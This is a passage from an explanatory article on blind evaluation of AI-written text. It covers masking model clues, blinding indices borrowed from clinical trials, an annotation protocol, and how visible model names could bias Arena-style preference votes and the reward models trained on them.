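| Without its first and last words, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 67.0% |
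| Paraphrased, then stripped in the same way | 55.9% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% |

The program was still right more than half the time about the most heavily masked text. People notice fewer patterns than a trained program does, so masking could work better on them. But paraphrasing did not fool the experts in Russell's study, whose majority vote was right about all 60 articles in that test.

Masking can also remove things that raters are supposed to judge:

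| Clue | How to hide it | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name in the answer | Replace it with a neutral word | Very little, unless the user asked for it |
| Headings, lists and bold text | Show every answer as plain text | Organisation that helps the reader |
| Stock phrases | Paraphrase the answer | The wording itself |
| Length | Request answers of equal length | Useful detail, or welcome brevity |
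| Response time | Show all answers after the same delay | Speed, which users care about |

Raters who see a fully paraphrased answer are partly judging the paraphraser's work. This may be acceptable if they are checking whether the facts are right, but not if they are deciding which answer is better written.

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) found that the same changes can make a text both more appealing and easier to recognise as AI-written. They had two AI models rewrite LinkedIn posts using four prompts. Compared with a simple request to refine the post, a prompt that also asked for a new idea led to higher ratings for trustworthiness and transparency, but readers also spotted AI in more of the posts (48.6% compared with 38.7%). Asking the model not to sound like AI didn't make the posts harder to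 spot than the simple prompt did, as readers spotted 44.6% of them.

For most purposes, it makes sense to hide only what real users wouldn't see or care about. Researchers can then measure how often raters guess the source.

### The guess check

Clinical researchers face the same problem when patients try to work out whether they got the drug or the placebo. Some trials therefore ask patients which they think they received. Bang's blinding index summarises the answers:

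blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all raters

Suppose 100 people rate an AI text. Afterwards, 60 correctly guess that AI wrote it, 20 guess that a person did, and 20 are unsure. The index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40. It would be 1 if everyone guessed correctly, 0 if equal numbers guessed correctly and wrongly, and −1 if everyone guessed wrongly.

In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) list 0.2 as a strict cut-off for successful blinding and 0.3 as a looser one, but warn against relying too much on either. The index is named after Bang.

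Researchers should calculate the index separately for each source, because many people guess "human" by default. Joos and colleagues' data show why. Each of their 214 participants rated one human post and three AI-rewritten ones, without hearing anything about AI, and only then guessed whether AI had been involved:

| Posts | Guessed right | Guessed wrong | Unsure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 144 | 48 | 22 | 0.45 |
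| AI-rewritten | 276 | 275 | 91 | 0.00 |

Joos and colleagues conclude that readers could not reliably detect AI, since only 49% of judgments were correct. But AI had rewritten three-quarters of the posts, so readers' tendency to guess "human" lowered their overall accuracy. They said AI was involved in 43% of the AI posts and 22% of the human ones, so they could tell the difference to some extent.

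The two indices also give a rough estimate of how much of a label effect remains in a blind comparison. Suspicion biases the comparison only if it falls on one source more than the other. If each unsure reader counts as half a guess for AI, readers suspected AI in 50.1% of the AI posts and 27.6% of the human ones. The difference, 22.5 percentage points, is half the sum of the indices:

share of label effect remaining = (index for AI texts + index for human texts) / 2

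If an AI label lowers ratings by 0.3 points, as it did for empathy in the experiment with physicians' and chatbot answers, a blind comparison with these guesses would still be biased by about 0.07 points. This assumes that suspecting a text is by AI affects ratings as much as a label does. The real bias could be smaller, since raters may not think about the source until someone asks.

If we apply the formula to Russell's experiment, about 5% of the label effect remains among inexperienced readers and 89% among frequent users. So blinding might work well with the general public and hardly at all with experienced annotators. However, Russell and colleagues asked both groups to look for AI-generated text, which ordinary raters may not do.

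Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give an example of how a single index can mislead. In an acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who had sham acupuncture also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. Nearly everyone believed the same thing, so belief could explain little of any difference between the groups. They also report a trial in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer had made the initial interpretation of a heart scan. The indices were 0.07 and 0.09, so the cardiologists were nearly blind to the source.

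### Good guesses and good answers

A high index doesn't prove that suspicion changed the ratings, because the ratings may have shaped the guesses. Raters who can't recognise AI writing but expect AI to give better advice might read pairs of answers, one by a person and one by AI, and then guess that AI wrote whichever they preferred. If they prefer the AI answer in 70 of 100 pairs, they will guess correctly 70 times and wrongly 30 times. The index is again 0.40, although their beliefs about the source didn't affect the ratings. Similarly, patients in a drug trial who feel better may conclude that they had the drug.

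Asking raters why they guessed a particular source helps a little, though people don't always know their reasons. An answer such as "It said 'vibrant' three times" suggests that the rater recognised the style, while "it was more helpful" suggests that the rater inferred the source from the quality.

Guessing a text's source correctly may not affect how raters score it. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants distinguished AI answers from therapists' answers well above chance, but how well they did so did not significantly predict their ratings.

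A low index can mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the raters were confidently right and half confidently wrong. In Adena and colleagues' study, the index for a real photo without a credit was only 0.06, although nearly half of the viewers wrongly thought AI had made it. If wrong beliefs are equally common for both sources, they mostly cancel in a comparison. They could still lower each source's average score, which matters when the goal is to measure how good a text is on its own.

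### What clinical trials found about blinding

Medical research has a longer record of testing whether blinding changes results, and the findings conflict. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and his colleagues reviewed trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. The unblinded assessors tended to report larger benefits from treatment. These trials resemble label experiments because the two groups judge the same thing with different information.

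Hróbjartsson was also the senior researcher on the later MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), which did not find this pattern. It compared the results of trials with and without blinding and found no evidence of an average difference, whether patients, healthcare providers or assessors were blinded. When it compared trials not described as double-blind with trials that were, the ratio of their results was 1.02 (interval 0.90 to 1.13), where 1 means no difference.

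Moustgaard and colleagues note that blinding may matter less than doctors had thought, but also that their study may have been too imprecise to detect an effect, or that other differences between the trials may have hidden one. They recommend that trials keep using blinding. The earlier reviews avoided differences between trials by comparing blinded and unblinded assessments within each trial, though they could include only the few trials that had both.

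Later evidence is still mixed. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, describe the research as inconsistent. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* compared 224 dental trials and found that treatment effects were 0.19 standardised units larger when neither patients nor assessors were blinded.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the trials measured. An assessor's hopes can affect a judgment of how well a patient walks, but they have little effect on a record of whether the patient died. *Compelling evidence from meta epidemiological studies*, a survey of this research, concludes that unblinded assessors substantially overestimate effects on subjective outcomes. This finding is the most relevant to annotation, because ratings of a text's empathy or quality are also subjective.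 The comparison is imperfect because doctors who assess a new treatment often want it to work, while annotators may not care which model wins.

### A protocol for blind annotation

The following steps put this evidence into practice, in the order a research team would take them.

1. Decide whether the rating is meant to measure the text or the reader's experience of it. Blinding suits a question about whether a summary is accurate. If people will know that their comforting message came from a chatbot, informed ratings may be the right target.

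2. Tell every rater the same true thing about the sources, such as "AI models wrote both answers" or "People wrote some of these texts and AI models wrote others." Saying nothing isn't neutral, because many people will assume a human author.

3. Remove model names from the answers, and also from file names, links and page titles. Generate the answers in advance, or show them all after the same delay, so that speed doesn't reveal the model. Raters who chat with a model live can simply ask for its name, so the software needs to hide its reply.

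4. Randomise which answer appears first. With AI judges, it is better to show each pair in both orders, since Koo and colleagues found that GPT-4 often chose whichever answer came first.

5. Record each answer's length, headings, lists, stock phrases and response time. This lets researchers check whether a model's lead depends on its style. They shouldn't automatically subtract the effect of style, because some questions need a long answer or a list. Simple counts are safer than asking an AI to describe the style. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit that measures 40 traits, shows how far AI annotators can disagree. For one OpenAI model's use of casual language, compared with GPT-4o's, the measured strength was 0.03 when Gemini was the annotator and 0.63 when Claude was.

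6. Ask raters to guess the source only after they have finished rating, and include "don't know" as an option. Joos and colleagues put the guesses in a separate part at the end. When Akpinar and colleagues asked for a guess about each research abstract, readers began looking for signs of AI. An annotator can't forget the question once she has heard it, so a long project should save it for her last day or use a separate group. The sessions should also be short. In *Can Humans Tell?*, guesses improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and got worse after about 30. That pattern must come from a few persistent people, since the average participant judged only about two texts.

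7. Give a small, separate group the same texts with randomly assigned labels. This measures the label effect directly. Multiplying it by the share that remains after blinding gives an estimate of the bias in the main ratings. About 270 readers per label would usually detect an effect as large as the average creative-writing penalty. Their ratings should stay out of the training data.

8. Report the instructions, what was masked, the results for the labelled group, and the number of right, wrong and unsure guesses for each source. Include results with and without any raters excluded for misremembering a label. According to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, most clinical trials don't measure the quality of their blinding at all.

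The labelled group matters most when the guess check gives a high index. If the labels barely change the ratings, correct guesses are probably harmless. If the labels change the ratings a lot, researchers should be cautious about a small lead for either source.

### False labels and debriefing

Randomly assigned labels will sometimes be false, so they will deceive some participants. The harm depends on the task. A false author label on a short story is unlikely to hurt anyone, but someone who describes a bereavement to a chatbot labeled as human may reveal things she would not have told a chatbot. A false "physician" label on medical advice could lead someone to follow advice that no physician has checked.

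Adena and colleagues avoided false statements. They told participants that the article was real but did not mention until the end that the image might be AI-generated. They argued that a warning would have made people scrutinise the image. Withholding information is easier to justify than lying, especially when the material is harmless, but participants may still feel misled.

Telling raters the truth afterwards can also reduce trust, as it did in Long's experiment with health messages. Annotators who discover that a developer gave them false labels may also doubt what it tells them on later projects. Researchers should still debrief people, because those who never learn the truth may go on believing a false claim about who advised or comforted them. Immediately after the study, researchers should give the real source of each text, correct any false information in it, and let people withdraw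 their data.

Some studies can do without false labels. Researchers can compare ratings made with true labels to ratings made with the source hidden, as Lim and Schmälzle did with the anti-vaping messages. They can also use texts that a person and an AI produced together. If ChatGPT drafted some advice and a physician edited it, "drafted by AI" and "edited by a physician" are both true, though each is incomplete. If a study does use false labels, researchers can warn participants beforehand that some information about authorship may be wrong and that they will learn the truth at the end. This respects participants' choice to take part, but it may make them doubt every label.

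Comparisons between AI models raise fewer problems. A developer can honestly tell annotators that AI wrote both answers and that they will learn the models' names only after they finish rating.

Companies that hide sources in a live product must also consider disclosure law, including the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* notes that laws and proposals in the EU and the United States already address the disclosure of AI content. A company can hide which models wrote two chatbot answers and still tell users that both came from AI. If it secretly mixes AI and human replies in customer service, users don't know when they are dealing with AI, so it should run that comparison with people who have agreed to take part in a study.

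## Preference data collected with model names on display

Developers can hide model names from the raters they pay, but they also collect preferences from people using AI products, who often know which model they are judging. If some of these people vote for a model because of its name, their votes will look like evidence that its answers are better. How much this matters depends on how the product collects preferences and what the developer wants to predict.

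### Four ways to collect a preference

| Method | What the person knows when judging | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comparison | That two AI models answered, with the names revealed after the vote | Two answers to one prompt |
| Side-by-side comparison with names | Both models' names | Two answers to one prompt |
| Thumbs up or down in one company's chatbot | The company, and often the model | One answer |
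| Choice from a model menu | The models' names, and sometimes their prices | No answer yet |

In both kinds of comparison, the same person judges two answers to the same prompt, so a harsh voter or a hard question affects both answers. Someone who gives a thumbs down judges a single answer only against her own standard, which can change.

When users pick a model from a menu, they choose before seeing its answer, so their choice mostly reflects reputation, habit and past experience. It also depends on which models are available. Arena's *Certain models not accessible in Direct or Side-by-Side modes* (2026) warns that an experiment may temporarily remove some models for some users. A user whose usual model is missing may pick another without having changed her opinion of either.

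Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, offers three of the four methods. In its battle mode, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. In side-by-side mode they pick the two models by name, and in direct mode they chat with one model of their choice and don't vote.

### What Arena counts and what it releases

Arena counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous towards its rankings, according to its *FAQ*. The names appear immediately after each vote, and any vote cast after that doesn't count. Votes in side-by-side mode don't count either, though Arena keeps them for research.

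Voters can try to get around the anonymity by asking a model who it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used this method to identify 64 unreleased models from ten companies. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that it has applied this filter more consistently since January. The filter can't catch voters who recognise a model by its style, and regular voters get some practice at recognising models each time an identity is revealed.

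Arena has released several sets of votes that include the models' names, which voters didn't see when voting. Its first set of conversations covered 20 models and more than 13,000 users, and the suggested uses included training models on human feedback. A log released in August 2024 has about 1.8 million votes but no prompts or answers. In July 2025, Arena (2025) released 140,000 conversations, each with its full text, the two models' names and the result. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version prepared for research, lists 53 models.

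About 70% of the votes in the July 2025 data were the first in their session. In the rest, the voter had already learned which models wrote the earlier answers. After each vote, Arena draws two new anonymous models and gives both the winning answer as context. The data include each vote's position in its session, so a cautious developer can keep only the first votes.

Names can also influence an anonymous vote through the conversation before it. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of direct chats, where users choose a model from a menu, into battles between two randomly chosen models. It has counted the votes from these battles since May. After voting, the user returns to the direct chat (Arena, 2026). Arena found that a model did better in these battles if it came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers. Popular companies would get this advantage more often,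 because more people choose their models.

The advantage may have a cause other than the name. In the 2025 data, Google's Gemini models did better when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model, perhaps because a model continues more smoothly from text like its own. Arena now corrects for the advantage with an added term in the Bradley–Terry formula. The correction works whatever the cause, because the same model sometimes follows an answer from its own company and sometimes one from another.

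### Students who knew which model they were judging

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates to compare answers by GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku to ten questions about digital circuits. They used EduArena, a platform from the company Turing, which sponsored the study. Students knew which model had written each answer and chose which two to compare. The researchers wanted to mirror how students really pick AI tools, including the influence of brands.

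Students preferred GPT most often, followed by Claude and then Gemini. An AI judge compared the answers with the official solutions and found that Gemini had got three questions right, and GPT and Claude two each. On the first seven questions, which every model got wrong, students marked the answer as correct in 68% of their judgments.

GPT may have won for reasons other than its name. Gemini was ahead by only one question, and students who couldn't spot the errors may have preferred GPT's explanations, which they rated the most consistent. GPT would also collect more preferences if more students chose to include it in their comparisons. Suppose the students made 240 comparisons, with GPT in 200 of them and each rival in 140. If they chose the winners by coin toss, GPT would win 100 times on average and each rival 70.

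The study can't separate these explanations because no group judged the answers blind. Thota and colleagues deliberately let brands influence the results, but the design doesn't measure how large that influence was.

### What a small name effect is worth

Arena reports its Bradley–Terry scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a share of the votes p converts to a lead of:

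lead in points = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

Two equally good models should each get half the votes. If one model's name raises its share to 55%, it gains 400 × log10(0.55 / 0.45), or about 35 Elo points, over the other. At 60%, it gains about 70.

The leading models are much closer together than that. On Arena's (2026) text leaderboard for November 22, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527 points, and the second model has 1,520. The tenth has 1,501 and the fifteenth has 1,493.

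| Share of votes between equally good models | Lead due to the name | Where the top model would rank without that many points |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | Level with 2nd |
| 55% | 35 | About 15th |
| 60% | 70 | About 70th |

The last row uses Arena's fuller table from mid-November. This table shows how easily a ranking based on named votes could go wrong. It isn't evidence that any model owes its place to its name, because Arena's votes are anonymous. The 55% and 60% are assumptions, because researchers have mostly tested name effects on AI judges rather than human ones. For comparison, the human label had an advantage of about 48 points over the AI label in Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary style.

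The published margins of error, such as ±10 points for the top score in the mid-November table, account only for chance variation, so they wouldn't show whether seeing model names affected raters' choices.

### Why more named votes don't help

When people see the models' true names, model A's lead over model B combines the difference in answer quality with the difference in the effects of their names. Suppose A wins 60% of named votes, a lead of 70 points. All 70 points could come from better answers, all 70 could come from the name, or each could contribute 35. A would win 60% of the votes in all three cases, so collecting more named votes can't show which explanation is right.

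Adding a third model doesn't help, because its quality and name effect are also unknown. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, meaning that no amount of such data can determine the quantity of interest.

If every answer carries its model's name, developers cannot correct for the name in the way they can correct for style. To correct for style, LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran Arena at the time, added answer length, headings and lists to the Bradley–Terry formula. That can work because the same model writes both long and short answers, so they could estimate the effect of length separately from the effect of the model. A term for the name would only duplicate the term for the model.

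Companies sometimes replace the model behind an unchanged name. If users don't know about the replacement, a sudden change in votes suggests that the new model is better or worse than the old one. It doesn't show how much the name affects votes compared with a rival's name.

To measure the effect of the names, some people need to judge the answers without names or with the names swapped. Suppose model A wins 57% of votes when the names are shown, a lead of 49 Elo points, and 52% when they are hidden, a lead of 14. The names then account for the other 35 points. Swapping the names would also work, as swapping the human and AI labels did in Haverals and Martin's experiment, but a company would have to lie to its users.

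### How a name could change a model's style

A reward model usually receives the prompt and the answer, but not the name of whoever wrote the answer. Leaving out the name can worsen name effects rather than prevent them. If a popular model gets extra votes because of its name, the reward model can only attribute those votes to something in the text, such as that model's style.

Suppose models X and Y are equally good, but X's name wins it 55% of named votes. X puts a bulleted list in 80% of its answers and Y in 20%, and voters don't care about lists. A thousand comparisons would look like this on average:

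| Which answer has a list | Comparisons | Wins for the answer with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Only X's | 640 | 352 |
| Only Y's | 40 | 18 |
| Both or neither | 320 | Does not apply |

When only one answer has a list, that answer wins 370 times out of 680, or 54%. A reward model trained on these votes would score answers with lists slightly higher. If a company used it to train a third model, that model would produce more lists, although no voter wanted them.

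The error is easy to find if the records include the models' names, because X wins 55% of the time whether or not it uses a list. Developers should keep the names in their records even when voters can't see them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test made of difficult Arena prompts, from training on Arena data. This suggests that such data can change a model a great deal. But the experiment didn't compare named votes with anonymous ones, so it can't show how much of a name effect would reach a reward model.

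To test whether reward models learn raters' bias toward a popular model's name, researchers could collect named and anonymous votes on the same pairs of answers and train one reward model on each set. Both reward models would then score new answers from models in neither set. If the one trained on named votes gave higher scores than the other did to answers that resembled the popular model's, it would have learned the name effect as a preference for style.

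### Who gives the thumbs up

Ratings collected inside a company's chatbot come from people who chose to use that chatbot. Suppose two chatbots give equally good answers, and fans of each approve of 80% of its answers while other users approve of 60%. If fans make up three-quarters of the first chatbot's users and a quarter of the second's, their approval rates will be 75% and 65%. If the first chatbot's other users then leave, its approval rate will rise to 80% even though its answers have not improved.

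Assigning models to users at random removes this difference, because every model then gets the same mix of users on average. Agent Arena, which Arena (2026) uses to rank AI agents on longer tasks, picks the model for each session at random. Users can approve or disapprove of every turn, and a task counts as a success if their last verdict on it is approval. Even with random assignment, a model's name can still affect its ratings unless the product hides it.

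### Standards that rise with each launch

Hiding names doesn't solve another problem with ratings of a single answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million anonymous Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say both were bad.

For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

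Chen and colleagues also found the trend within individual voters over time, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain it. Harder prompts could be another cause, but the rise was still 1.57 points after accounting for each prompt's language, topic, difficulty and length. The log has no prompt text, so some changes in what people asked could have gone unnoticed. The most likely explanation is that people expected more as better models came out.

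If the same thing happens with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a chatbot that never changes will slowly lose approval. Pooling several years of ratings will also make older models' answers look better than they were, because people judged them by a lower standard. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings could then learn to give higher scores to an outdated style.

Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift from a model's votes by estimating each month's change from pairs that didn't include the model, then subtracting it. This cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

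The correction works because the drift affected all the models in much the same way. But a launch can also change what people expect from one model. Users who have read for weeks that a new model is brilliant may judge it more leniently, or be disappointed by answers they would have accepted from a lesser-known one. A developer can't measure that change from votes on other models, and would need anonymous ratings of the new model from the same weeks.

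### Repairing named data

The simplest remedy is to leave named votes out of the ranking, as Arena does. This loses less information than it seems to, because named votes corrected with anonymous ones add nothing to the overall ranking. Suppose a developer has millions of named votes and uses a smaller set of anonymous votes to estimate each model's name effect. In the example with a 49-point named lead and a 14-point anonymous lead, the name effect is 49 − 14 = 35 points. Subtracting it from the named lead gives 49 − 35 = 14, which is the anonymous result again.

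Votes cast with model names shown can add information if several models share a name effect. If the name "Gemini" changes every Gemini model's ratings by the same amount, the effect cancels when two of them compete, and named votes between them are as good as anonymous ones. But people also react to version numbers, so this assumption could fail when a company compares its new model with its old one.

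Named votes are more useful for training a reward model, which has to learn what makes one answer better than another. The developer can include name effects in the Bradley–Terry formula during training and leave them out afterwards. The reward model then learns from how often X's answers with lists win compared with its answers without them. Anonymous votes are still essential, because without them the estimated effect of X's name could include a real difference in quality, which would be lost when the name effects are left out. The formula also assumes that a name helps all of a model's answers equally. If a famous name helps most when people can't check an answer, some bias will remain.

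A developer that has only votes cast with model names visible can still collect votes with the names hidden by showing a sample of the stored answers to new raters. These raters may disagree with the original users for other reasons, since they didn't write the prompts and may not know what the users needed, so it is better to show the names to a random half of them and hide the names from the other half.

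For future data, the product can hide the model names in a random share of comparisons. The assignment has to be automatic, because people who choose to see the names may differ from those who don't. The named and anonymous results then come from the same kind of user in the same week, so neither a change in users nor rising standards can explain the difference between them.

### When the name belongs in the data

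Hiding model names gives the wrong answer to some questions. The Chatbot Arena team (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues) calls human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in its presentation *Chatbot Arena*. People who pay for a chatbot know its name, and if the name makes them more confident in its answers, they may be more satisfied with it than anonymous votes would predict. To forecast how many customers will renew, a company should therefore use ratings from people who know the name.

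Such a forecast can fail quickly, because a scandal or a rival's launch can change how a model's name affects ratings. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right, as the circuit students showed by accepting many wrong answers.

Displayed names are less of a problem when a company tests two versions of its own chatbot on randomly chosen users. If both versions carry the same name and users don't know which one they have, the average effect of the name cancels when the versions are compared. The company can then use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to choose between the versions, and the overall share of thumbs-up ratings to estimate how satisfied its current users are.

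Training is different because it can change a model's answers but not its reputation. If 35 points of a 49-point lead come from the name, a rival that copies the leader's style can gain at most the other 14. It might lose votes if the style it copies, like the lists in the example, wasn't what people liked.
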